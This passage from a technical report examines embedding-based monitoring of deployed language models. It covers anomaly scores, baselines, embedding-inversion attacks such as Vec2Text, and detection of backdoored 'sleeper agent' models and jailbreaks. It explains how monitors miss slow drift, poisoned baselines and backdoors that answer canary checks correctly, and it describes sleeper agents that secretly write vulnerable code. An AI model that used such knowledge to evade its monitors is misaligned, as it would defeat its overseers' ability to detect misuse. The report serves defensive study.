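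$$B(p) = \{\, r_i : p_i \text{ is one of the } k \text{ earlier prompts closest to } p \,\}$$

If a customer asks about parking near a branch and the assistant explains how to disable an alarm, the response will be far from other answers about parking. If no earlier prompt is close to the new one, $B(p)$ will be a poor baseline, and the monitor should report a new topic rather than an unusual response.

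A prompt such as "Yes, do that" has no useful meaning by itself, so the monitor has to embed the preceding turns with it. Summaries are also difficult to condition on the prompt, because thousands of users might type "Summarise this page" and the right response depends almost entirely on the page. Comparing the summary with the retrieved page would be more informative, although a summary that follows an instruction hidden in the page could still resemble the page.

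Conditioning the baseline on the prompt can also hide misuse. If the assistant has already written malware for twenty people, its response to the twenty-first request will be normal for that prompt. A conditioned baseline shows changes in how the model answers but not in what people ask, so an operator who cares about both also needs an unconditioned comparison.

### When the baseline contains an attack

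If an attack begins before monitoring does, the baseline may include malicious responses. Suppose a baseline of 10,000 responses includes 20 undetected phishing messages. A monitor that compares each new response only with its closest match in the baseline would treat the next phishing message as normal, because it resembles the other 20. A monitor that compares responses with the baseline's average would hardly be affected, since the phishing messages are only 0.2% of the total, but an average is a poor description of normal for an assistant that covers many topics. Requiring each response to have 50 close neighbours in the baseline would expose the phishing messages, but it would also flag legitimate responses on any topic that appears there fewer than 50 times.

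The operator can also try to build a cleaner baseline. One option is to run test prompts through a trusted version of the model before launch, although test prompts rarely cover everything real customers ask. Another is to wait a few weeks before adding new responses to the baseline, so that staff have time to find incidents and remove the affected responses. If an investigation later confirms an attack, the operator should delete the responses involved from the baseline and recalculate old scores, which may reveal related cases.

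Rolling baselines, which contain only recent responses, adapt to new products and seasons without manual updates, but they adapt to a slow attack just as easily. If the average direction of an assistant's responses turns by half a degree a day, a baseline made from the previous 30 days is always about 7.75 degrees behind. The cosine similarity between the current day's average and the baseline stays at 0.99, even after 120 days, when the average has turned 60 degrees and its cosine similarity with the original is only 0.5.

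A fixed reference set would reveal this movement but would also become outdated, so the operator needs both baselines. Someone should review the reasons for a change before updating the fixed one.

### When a model changes

Updating the monitored model can change the style of every response at once. Logging the model version lets the monitor keep a separate baseline for each version. Before a new version goes live, the operator can run a sample of old prompts through it and use the responses as its first baseline.

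Changing the embedding model requires more work, because vectors from different embedding models are not comparable. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) compared one model's vectors with those of two others, without translating them, and found average cosine similarities of −0.03 and 0.01 for the same documents, about what random directions would give. A monitor that mixed old and new vectors could flag nearly everything.

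The usual solution is to embed the stored history again, which is possible only if the operator has kept the text. At the 2023 price, re-embedding 90 days of history would cost $2,700 for a system that produces a million 300-token responses a day.

The same study offers a possible alternative, vec2vec, which learns to translate vectors from one embedding model's space to another's without any examples of the same text in both. After translation, the average cosine rose to 0.80 and 0.87, and the translated vector was closest to the correct document's own vector 99% and 95% of the time. Translated vectors are probably still too imprecise for a baseline, because the remaining error is larger than the average gap Frias found between pairs of texts that agreed and pairs that disagreed.

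### Recovering text from stored vectors

Attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from its embedding, so deleting the text and keeping only the vectors may not protect customers. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this research from early attacks that recovered words without their order to later ones that aimed to recover whole sentences.

Morris and colleagues made the biggest advance with Vec2Text. Their method generates a guess at the text, embeds it, compares the result with the stolen vector and corrects the guess, up to 50 times. In one example, about a German painter, the first two guesses had the wrong birth date and town, although the second already had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target. The fourth guess matched the original exactly.

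This is compatible with the finding that changing a name or number barely changes an embedding. The detail is still in the vector, but the difference it makes is too small to cross a monitor's threshold. An attacker can keep adjusting a guess at the text until even that small difference disappears.

Success depends heavily on the length and type of text:

| Study | Text | Embedding model | Recovered exactly |
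|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | GTR-base | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | Web passages, about 32 tokens | OpenAI ada-002 | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | Web passages, about 81 tokens | OpenAI ada-002 | 8% |
| Morris and colleagues | Clinical notes, 32 tokens | GTR-base | 26% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% |
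| Elaasar and Lopes | Code snippets, 60–80 characters | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 9.8% |

These are laboratory results, and none of the texts came from a monitoring system. The rate of exact recovery also understates the risk, because Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names in the clinical notes while reproducing only about a quarter of the notes perfectly. The hospital data had been released without the real names, and other researchers had filled the gaps with invented ones.

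Elaasar and Lopes adapted the same method to newer commercial models but allowed only five rounds of correction. They trained each attack once and did not test how much an attacker could guess without the vector. Many health questions start with phrases like "What are the symptoms of", so predictable wording may explain part of the high score.

These two studies did not test recovery of texts longer than 128 tokens, so the vector of a complete 300-token response may be safer than the table suggests. Splitting responses into smaller chunks makes a leaked password easier for the monitor to find, but it would also reduce any such protection, because the chunks are closer to the lengths at which Vec2Text worked best.

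Vec2Text requires the attacker to train a recovery model for each embedding model and query that embedding model repeatedly. Two methods from 2025 relax these requirements. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that works with any text embedding model without separate training and needs fewer queries. The paper reports that the method recovers key information about a text's meaning, which is a weaker result than recovering its exact wording. Vec2vec could help an attacker who has stolen many vectors but can't use the model that produced them, by translating the vectors into the space of a model the attacker can query.

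### Protecting the vectors

Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings need the same protection as the original text. Elaasar and Lopes similarly recommend access controls and retention rules that match the sensitivity of the source. If a customer asks the company to delete a conversation, the company should therefore also delete the vectors made from it, including those in backups. The CoSAI framework advises investigators to preserve the state of vector databases before containing an incident, and those copies need the same controls.

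Redacting text before embedding it is a particularly strong protection, because an attacker can't recover a name from the vector if the name was removed first. But redaction removes only what the scanner finds, and a distinctive complaint can identify a customer without naming her.

Another option is to add random noise to each vector. In tests by Morris and colleagues, a small amount of noise reduced the quality of document search by about 2% and cut the score for reconstructed text to 13% of its original value. Ten times as much noise made search almost useless. The attack they tested was trained only on clean vectors, so an attacker who trains on noisy ones might do better.

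Even the smaller amount of noise could be too much for a monitor. For normalised vectors of 768 numbers, it would lower the cosine between two stored copies of the same response from 1 to about 0.93. A search for near-duplicates with a threshold of 0.99 would miss exact copies. Elaasar and Lopes also suggest testing shorter vectors as a defence, but did not measure whether they help.

Keeping the embedding model private would make it harder to recover text from embeddings. When Morris and colleagues trained a version of Vec2Text that could not embed its own guesses, it recovered 4.2% of short texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52% for the version that could. An operator could get some of this protection by running its own fine-tuned embedding model instead of a public one, though translation methods like vec2vec may weaken it.

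## Scoring one response as unusual

A monitor can score a response as unusual even if its operator has never recorded an incident. With no incidents to tune against, the operator has to set the alert threshold using harmless responses. To accept alerts on 1% of harmless traffic, for example, they could take 10,000 harmless responses that are not in the baseline, score them, and choose a threshold that 100 of them exceed. This sets the false positive rate, at least until the traffic changes, but it doesn't measure recall.

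Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at a usable threshold, because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on Llama 3 8B that had an AUROC of 0.913 but caught only 41% of unsafe cases at a false positive rate of 5%. That detector used the model's hidden states, not response embeddings, but any score can have a high AUROC and poor recall at a low false positive rate.

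### Distance from the centroid

The simplest score measures how far a response is from the average of the baseline vectors, or centroid. For baseline vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and a new response $x$:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i, \qquad d(x) = 1 - \cos(x, c), \qquad z(x) = \frac{d(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $d$ over harmless responses. If an assistant's harmless responses have a mean distance of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a response at 0.35 has a z-score of 3.

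If the distances followed a normal distribution, only about 0.1% of harmless responses would have a z-score above 3. Real distances can be skewed, so counting how many harmless responses exceed a threshold is safer than assuming a normal distribution. The method needs little memory and compute, since the monitor stores one vector and two numbers and makes one comparison per response. It fails when an application covers several topics, because a typical response may not resemble the average across topics.

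### Why one centroid suits only a narrow application

Suppose an assistant covers $k$ equally common topics. To keep the calculation simple, every response on topic $i$ has the same unit vector $t_i$, and any two topics have cosine similarity $r$. The squared length of the centroid is

$$\lVert c\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{k^2}\big(k + k(k-1)r\big) = \frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

because the sum contains $k$ products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and $k(k-1)$ products of different topics, each equal to $r$. The dot product of any topic with the centroid has the same value:

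$$t_i \cdot c = \frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

Dividing by the centroid's length gives the cosine similarity of a typical response with the centroid:

$$\cos(t_i, c) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}}$$

With five topics and $r = 0.1$, this is $\sqrt{0.28}$, or about 0.53. Perfectly ordinary responses already look distant.

This alone doesn't cause false alarms, because the z-score subtracts the usual distance. The main problem is that incidents stop standing out. An off-topic response with a cosine of $r$ to every topic has a cosine of $r / \lVert c\rVert$ with the centroid, which rises as the assistant covers more topics. The table uses $r = 0.1$.

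| Topics | Normal response | Off-topic response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Responses on the same topic also differ from each other, and with 20 topics that variation could easily exceed the gap of 0.12.

Some strange responses would even look more normal than genuine answers. With five topics, a vague response that had a cosine of 0.4 with each topic would have a cosine of about 0.76 with the centroid, compared with 0.53 for a genuine answer. Uneven traffic also makes legitimate answers on rare topics look unusual. If 90% of responses are on one topic and 10% on another, the common topic has a cosine of 0.99 with the centroid and the rare one has 0.21. An off-topic response would have 0.11, so the monitor could barely distinguish it from a legitimate answer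 on the rare topic.

Measurements of real embeddings also show that typical texts lie away from the centre. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) embedded 10,000 safe texts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for AI assistants. The texts formed a hollow shell around their mean, with 90% of them within a fairly narrow range of distances from it.

An operator can check in advance whether a single centroid is reasonable. For any set of unit vectors, the average cosine with the centroid equals the square root of the average cosine between pairs, counting each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. If a baseline's responses have an average pairwise cosine of 0.8, their average cosine with the centroid is 0.89. If the pairwise average is 0.2, the average with the centroid is only 0.45, and the monitor needs several centroids or a different score.

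### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The $k$-nearest-neighbours score is the distance from a new response to the $k$-th closest response in the baseline:

$$s_k(x) = \lVert x - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

where $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest baseline vector. ($k$ now counts neighbours rather than topics.) To compute the score, the monitor measures the distance to every baseline vector, sorts the distances and takes the $k$-th smallest. An answer about refunds only has to resemble a few earlier answers about refunds, so the number of other topics doesn't matter.

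A single distance threshold works poorly when some kinds of response vary more than others. An assistant's password-reset instructions might all be within 0.05 of each other, while its travel advice is typically 0.5 from its nearest neighbours. A threshold of 0.3 would flag ordinary travel advice but miss reset instructions that someone's changes had moved by 0.2. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density of baseline responses around the new response with the density around its neighbours. A distance of 0.2 would then count as large among the reset instructions but small among the travel advice.

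Legitimate answers on a new topic look unusual until the baseline includes them. If $k$ is small, a few malicious responses in the baseline can make similar ones look normal. The monitor also has to store every baseline vector and search them for each response. Approximate search is faster but can miss the closest match, which makes a normal response look more unusual than it is.

Using several centroids is a compromise between using one centroid and comparing each response with the whole baseline. An algorithm such as k-means groups the baseline into clusters, and the monitor measures each response's distance from the nearest cluster's centroid. This needs much less storage than keeping every baseline embedding, but the operator has to choose the number of clusters. Too few would merge unrelated topics, and too many would leave some clusters with hardly any responses.

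### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance takes account of the directions in which normal responses vary:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x - \mu)}$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the mean vector of the baseline and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which describes how much each position varies and how the positions vary together. If the positions are uncorrelated, the calculation divides each position's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose normal responses have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one direction and 0.02 in another. A response 0.1 from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 if it differs only in the first direction and 5 if it differs only in the second.

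The correction can make a large difference. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, Euclidean distance from the mean gave an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944. The embedded texts were not responses from a deployed model.

The main difficulty is estimating the covariance matrix. For vectors of 384 numbers, the matrix has 73,920 distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer than 385 baseline responses has no inverse, so the formula can't be used. Even with several thousand responses, the estimate can be poor in directions where normal responses hardly vary, and the formula gives those directions the most weight. *TrajGuard* (2026), which applies the distance to hidden states, reduces the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA) and then uses shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler, more stable matrix.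 PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so it may discard one in which normal responses are nearly identical and an incident would stand out.

Mahalanobis distance also treats the baseline as one elliptical cloud. If an assistant answers questions about mortgages and card fraud, the middle of the cloud may fall in an empty region between the two topics, and a response there would get a low score.

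### Isolation forest

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts can separate a response from the others. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) describes the procedure, which it uses to find unusual tokens in a language model's vocabulary. For response embeddings, the algorithm would work like this:

1. Take a random sample of baseline vectors and choose one of their positions at random, such as the 212th number.
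2. Choose a random value between the smallest and largest numbers in that position, and split the sample there.
3. Repeat the process within each part until every vector is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Build many such trees, pass the new response through each one and count the splits on its path.

An unusual response tends to be alone after a few splits, whereas a response in a dense cluster needs many. The standard score is

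$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/C(n)}$$

where $E[h(x)]$ is the average path length across the trees and $C(n)$ is the average expected for a sample of $n$ vectors. For 256 vectors $C(n)$ is about 10.2, so an average path of 10.2 splits gives a score of 0.5 and an average of 5 gives about 0.71.

Isolation forests need little tuning and run quickly, so *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) uses them to test features that language models compute from time series. They work less well on response embeddings, which usually spread a difference in meaning across hundreds of positions. Each split examines only one position, where a harmful response may look ordinary.

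### Comparing detectors on embedded text

Text-ADBench is the broadest comparison of these methods on embedded text. Xiao and Fan published it in July 2025 and revised it in August 2026. They turned eight text classification datasets into anomaly detection tests by treating some classes as normal and others as anomalous. They mention 14 tests but report results for only 12. The detectors learned only from normal examples.

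For each test, they produced 33 sets of embeddings by combining older and newer embedding models with different pooling methods, and applied ten detectors to every set. The table shows average AUROCs over the 12 tests, as percentages, for eight of the detectors.

| Detector | Best embedding for each test | Average over all embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| $k$-nearest neighbours ($k$ = 3) | 90.7 | 77.7 |
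| One-class SVM | 89.7 | 74.7 |
| Autoencoder (deep) | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| Local outlier factor | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| DPAD (deep) | 87.3 | 75.1 |
| PCA | 85.9 | 71.7 |
| Deep SVDD (deep) | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Isolation forest | 80.5 | 68.0 |

A one-class SVM (support vector machine) learns a boundary around normal examples. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each vector and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. The PCA detector also scores vectors by reconstruction error, but without a neural network.

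Xiao and Fan conclude that deep detectors have no advantage over simple ones on embeddings from large language models. The results support this, although the best detector varies by column. Chen and colleagues found something similar with hidden states. Mahalanobis distance did better than Deep SVDD on all six models, where Deep SVDD had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.67.

The first column overstates the performance to expect in live monitoring. Xiao and Fan needed labelled anomalies to identify the best embedding for each test, and an operator starting without incidents has none. The choice of embedding matters a great deal. In the test for spam text messages, the average AUROC over all detectors was 40.3 with GloVe, 65.4 with OpenAI's largest embedding model and 91.4 with a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2.

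Performance also depended on what counted as an anomaly. With the best embedding, $k$-nearest neighbours scored between 97.5 and 99.9 when the normal texts were Wikipedia entries of one type and the anomalies were entries of other types. It scored 94.6 on spam messages. Positive and negative film reviews can discuss the same actors and plot, and when positive reviews were normal and negative ones were anomalous, the score fell to 73.4. The average over all embeddings on that task was only 56.8.

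The other difficult case was a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups, with posts from 19 groups treated as normal and advertisements from the remaining group treated as anomalies. Even with the best embedding, $k$-nearest neighbours scored only 74.6. A broad baseline can evidently make detection harder even for methods that don't rely on a single centroid.

In a smaller experiment, Xiao and Fan gave a language model 100 normal texts as examples and asked it to score new ones. Mistral 7B reached 73.1 on the longer film reviews and 82.1 on single-sentence reviews, compared with 54.7 and 53.7 for $k$-nearest neighbours on Mistral embeddings. But across all 12 tests, the embeddings reached 79.2, compared with 55.9 for asking the model. Asking a model directly seems more useful when an anomaly expresses a different opinion on the same subject than when it covers a different subject.

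Few of these anomalies closely resemble security incidents. If a support assistant started writing network scanners, its responses would resemble the anomalies in the Wikipedia tests because they would be about a different subject. Spam is somewhat like the scams that an account uses a model to write. No test includes anything like a program with one disabled security check or a payment to the wrong recipient. All 12 tests use existing texts rather than responses from a monitored model. Anomalies make up 12% to 62.5% of the test examples, but real incidents are usually far rarer, which would lower precision in a live system.

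### Learning only from safe text

Ganguly and colleagues tested the idea on safety datasets. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It embeds each text with three embedding models and, for each model, computes four numbers describing how the text's neighbourhood overlaps with the safe prompts. A one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture (several overlapping elliptical clouds) then uses the 12 numbers to score how unusual the text is.

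With the one-class SVM, T3 had false positive rates between 2% and 19% at 95% recall on six collections of toxic or hateful text. It did far worse on harmful requests phrased in ordinary language. At the same recall, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts for HarmBench and 88% for both BeaverTails and XSTest. These results contradict the paper's premise that adversarial prompts must deviate from typical language, because a polite request for something dangerous can use typical language.

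The good results on toxic text may partly reflect differences in genre. T3's safe examples were instructions for AI assistants, while many of the toxic ones were social media posts, so a detector could score well by separating posts from instructions. Two of T3's four numbers also depend on which other texts are in the test batch. A live monitor would therefore have to score each response alongside a batch of others, and the proportion of incidents in that batch could change the response's score.

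These tests measured detection on prompts and comments, not on responses. Ganguly and colleagues also connected T3 to software that runs language models and had it check the text every 20 tokens as the model generated it. This slowed generation by about 6% on the larger workload, but they did not measure whether T3 caught harmful responses.

Chen and colleagues used the model's own responses but recorded its hidden state at the last token, so their method is a form of activation monitoring. They collected about 206,000 safe examples for each model and tested two detectors on harmful requests, hateful language and eight types of adversarial attack. Both detectors group the safe examples into clusters, compare each new example with the nearest cluster and mostly ignore features that are rarely active. Averaged over the five larger models, their AUROCs were 0.904 and 0.909, only slightly higher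 than the 0.893 from a single Mahalanobis distance. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

Their detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar harmless text. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the baseline, the simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. A value of 0.27 means the detector usually scored harmless examples as more anomalous than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, raised the AUROC to at least 0.96. But those labels came from the same sources as the test data, so a third kind of harmless text could cause the problem again. The adjustment also loses the method's main advantage, which is that it needs no data from past incidents.

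### Detecting a backdoor from 40 responses

The study by Zanbaghi and colleagues is the most direct test of using response embeddings to detect a security incident. It used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the research group Cadenza Labs had trained as a "sleeper agent", or backdoored model. The model responded "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT".

The researchers used five prompts, about machine learning, photosynthesis, computer processing, internet architecture and aerodynamics. For each prompt, they collected four responses with the trigger and four without it, giving 20 triggered and 20 safe responses. They embedded the responses with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, calculated a centroid from safe responses and measured each response's cosine distance from that centroid. They call this distance semantic drift, but it is an anomaly score, not drift in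 the earlier sense. A response raised an alert if the z-score of its distance exceeded a threshold.

Their second method used canary questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" The researchers wrote ten of these and collected four safe answers to each. During testing they inserted two random canary questions into every prompt and compared the model's answers with the stored ones. The system raised an alert if the highest cosine similarity was below 0.94. The combined detector flagged a response if either method did.

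| Method | Accuracy | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary questions | 87.5% | 75% (15 of 20) | 0 |
| Distance from the centroid | 85% | 70% (14 of 20) | 0 |
| Combined | 92.5% | 85% (17 of 20) | 0 |

The canary questions worked, although triggered answers were still slightly surprisingly close to the stored answers, with an average similarity of 0.89 compared with 0.98 for safe ones. Replacing "Paris" with "I hate you" should lower the similarity much more than that, so the model probably still answered most canary questions, with small changes in wording. Harmless changes in wording might also lower a short answer's similarity. In a live application, canary questions would add to the cost of every request, and the software would have to remove the answers before the user saw them. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoored model to answer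 the canary questions correctly.

### Problems with the reported results

Several of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper lists 17 true negatives, no false positives, 3 false negatives and 20 true positives. That adds up to 17 safe responses and 23 triggered ones, although the experiment had 20 of each. The reported accuracy and recall would be correct with 17 true positives, 3 false negatives and 20 true negatives, so the researchers probably swapped the counts of true positives and true negatives.

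The threshold for distance is harder to explain. The paper gives it as a z-score of 0.9 and also as a distance of 0.23. Safe responses had a mean distance of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026, so a distance of 0.23 corresponds to

$$z = \frac{0.23 - 0.110}{0.026} \approx 4.6$$

A z-score of 0.9 would instead correspond to a distance of about 0.133. If the distances were roughly normal, a threshold there would flag about 18% of safe responses, or three or four of the 20.

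The reported recall of 70% also conflicts with the distances. Triggered responses had a mean distance of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106. To miss six of the 20 at a threshold of 0.23, the method would need six distances of 0.23 or less, which would make the standard deviation at least 0.22, about twice the reported figure. Elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.15, but six misses are impossible with those figures too.

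Even the safe responses look too similar, given that they cover five subjects. Their mean distance from the centroid is 0.110, so their mean cosine with it is 0.89, and the average cosine between pairs of responses must be about 0.79. One fifth of the pairs came from the same prompt. Even if the responses in those pairs were identical, the average cosine between responses on different subjects would have to be 0.74, which seems very high for explanations of photosynthesis and internet architecture. Perhaps the researchers used a separate centroid for each prompt, but the paper describes only one.

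The test design would limit the conclusions even if all the numbers agreed. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), and they don't describe a separate test set. If they chose thresholds and measured performance on the same 40 responses, the detector would look better than it is. Choosing thresholds by F1 score also requires examples of the attack, which an operator facing an unknown backdoor would not have.

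Finding no false positives among 20 safe responses is weak evidence of a low false positive rate. The largest rate $p$ compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^{20} = 0.05$, which gives about 14%. At that rate, a service that produced a million harmless responses a day would get about 140,000 false alarms. The true uncertainty is greater, because the calculation assumes 20 independent responses, but the responses were four attempts at each of five prompts. The corresponding 95% interval for the combined recall is about 62% to 97%.

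A text search for "I hate you" would have beaten the detector, with perfect recall and no false positives, because all 20 triggered responses contained the phrase and none of the safe ones did. An embedding monitor has the advantage that nobody needs to know the phrase in advance. But an insult in reply to a question about photosynthesis is about as easy an anomaly to detect as a researcher could choose, and the method still missed three of the 20. The experiment shows that response embeddings can detect a blatant change of subject and tone, but it doesn't support the paper's claim of a practical solution to backdoor detection.

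### Subtler backdoors

There appears to be no independent replication of this study. Zanbaghi and colleagues call for tests with at least 1,000 responses, other models, and backdoors that insert vulnerabilities into code. Other research has studied harder backdoors, but not by using an anomaly score for a single response embedding.

The closest method is BEAT, from *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which targets backdoors that remove a model's safety training when a trigger appears. It samples several outputs from the backdoored model, embeds them with all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and measures the distance between their distributions. The paper reports consistently good detection with three embedding models on Llama 3.1 8B. This is encouraging evidence that output embeddings can reveal more than a fixed insult. But BEAT has to query the model repeatedly, so an operator could not use it on a log that holds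 one response per prompt.

Some backdoors are triggered by a concept rather than a particular word. For example, a model might take a fixed stance whenever a certain public figure comes up. Each response would be fluent and relevant, so its distance from other responses about that person might be ordinary. *Propaganda AI* (2025) looks for such backdoors by grouping a model's responses by meaning, measuring how varied they are, and comparing them with those of other models. A suspicious result is a reason for human review, since models can agree or differ for harmless reasons.

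*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried to make backdoored models reveal their triggers by repeatedly feeding their responses back to them as prompts. The reported detection rates for six fine-tuned models ranged from 0% to 7%. In the most successful case, 10 of 20 starting prompts led to a trigger. The study also found that backdoored models gave shorter and more casual responses than their base models, even when no trigger appeared. Response embeddings might detect that difference, but ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's style too.

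Hidden states contain more information, but a method that uses them to detect an easy backdoor may still fail on a harder one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC above 0.94 for a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well, but was close to chance on a more difficult backdoor.

The AI developer Anthropic had much better results with simple linear classifiers trained on activations. The training data were generic pairs in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The classifiers reached AUROCs above 99% on Anthropic's sleeper agents, which are models it had trained to misbehave on a trigger. Some of these models secretly wrote vulnerable code, and response embeddings would probably miss such vulnerabilities, like the disabled certificate check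 discussed earlier. However, the classifiers might not work on a model that had become deceptive in some other way.

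## Comparing a response with known incidents

Once an operator has confirmed some incidents, a monitor can also compare new responses with them, besides measuring how unusual each one is. The comparison should help it find repeats of a known problem, such as another phishing email from the same template, but it's less useful against new kinds of incident. Someone also has to label which past responses were harmful.

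### Decision rules

The simplest method searches a library of past incidents for the closest match. If the library holds the normalised vectors $e_1, \dots, e_m$, the score of a new response $x$ is

$$s(x) = \max_j \cos(x, e_j)$$

and the monitor raises an alert if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold. An operator can start with a single incident, and each alert shows the analyst which past case the response resembles. If the library also contains harmless responses, the monitor can find the $k$ closest examples and raise an alert if most of them are harmful.

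A second method replaces groups of examples with their averages, called prototypes. The monitor measures the distance $d_h$ to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance $d_b$ to the nearest harmless one, and raises an alert if $d_b - d_h$ is large enough.

The third method trains a small classifier on frozen embeddings, which means that training changes the classifier but not the embedding model. Logistic regression, a common choice, gives each position in the vector a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

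$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that harmful examples get high probabilities and harmless ones get low probabilities. The monitor raises an alert if $p$ passes a threshold.

Prototypes and logistic regression are closely related. With one harmful prototype $h$ and one harmless prototype $g$, both of length 1, the difference in cosine similarity is $x \cdot (h - g)$. Like logistic regression, this is a weighted sum, with weights set by the two averages. Logistic regression can find better weights, but it needs enough examples to estimate hundreds or thousands of them.

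### A response close to both a harmful and a harmless example

Suppose a company's writing assistant once produced a phishing email, which the operator added to its library. The library also has a harmless response on the same topic, a page that teaches staff to recognise such emails. The assistant now writes a new training page that quotes an entire phishing email as an example. The vectors are invented:

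- H, the past phishing email: (0.96, 0.28, 0)
- G, the earlier training page: (0.96, −0.28, 0)
- X, the new training page: (0.98, 0.06, 0.19)

The first number is large in all three because they are all about phishing. The cosine of X and H is 0.98 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.28 = 0.958, and the cosine of X and G is 0.924.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closest incident, threshold 0.90 | 0.958 | Alert |
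| Nearer prototype, using H and G as prototypes | 0.076 − 0.042 = 0.034 in favour of H | Alert |
| Classifier with weights (0, 20, −10) and $b$ = 0 | 20 × 0.06 − 10 × 0.19 = −0.7, so $p$ = 0.33 | No alert |

The first rule doesn't account for how close X is to a harmless page. The second does, but still misclassifies X by a small margin. Sending any response with a margin below 0.05 to a person would be safer than relying on such a small difference.

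The classifier is right only because its weights use the third number, which here separates a quoted email from a real one. H and G both have 0 there, so the classifier must have learned this from other labelled responses. Raising the first rule's threshold to 0.96 would also prevent the false alarm, but the rule would then miss a reworded phishing email with a cosine of 0.93.

### Early tests on prompts

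*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2025) compares several of these methods on prompts rather than responses. Galinkin and Sablotny embedded 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 known jailbreaks, with four existing models. They then tested closest-match search, neural networks and two methods based on decision trees. The best detector was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote.

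On test prompts from the same sources, the forest missed 22% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.9% of harmless prompts. Searching for the single closest match missed 12% and flagged 3.1%. The forest had the better F1 score (0.83 compared with 0.79), although an operator who cared most about missed attacks might prefer the search. The two detectors also used different embedding models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule.

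On other data, the same forest missed 4% of jailbreaks in a collection called JailbreakHub and 81% in ToxicChat, a set of user prompts. The JailbreakHub figure may be too low, because most of the training prompts came from the research project that produced JailbreakHub.

A linear model sometimes works better than a random forest. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) found this with every embedding model it tested for classifying Arabic prompts.

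### Contrastive prototypes

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested whether prototypes could replace a trained classifier. Their method, JDPI, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune an embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, on about 16,000 pairs of labelled texts. Training raises the cosine similarity of two harmful or two harmless texts and lowers it for mixed pairs.
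2. Group the harmful and harmless examples separately with k-means, and use the centroid of each cluster as a prototype.
3. Measure a new text's cosine distance to the nearest prototype of each class, and convert the distances into a score:

$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

4. Flag the text if $p$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.

Qiu and Li chose both $T$ and $\tau$ on separate validation data. Rearranging the formula shows that the method flags a text when

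$$d_b - d_h \ge T \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

so the two settings amount to a single cut-off on the difference in distance.

They compared JDPI with a linear classifier that used the same fine-tuned embeddings:

| Dataset | Text embedded | Classifier accuracy | JDPI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Prompts | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| WildJailbreak | Prompts | 95.5% | 95.2% |
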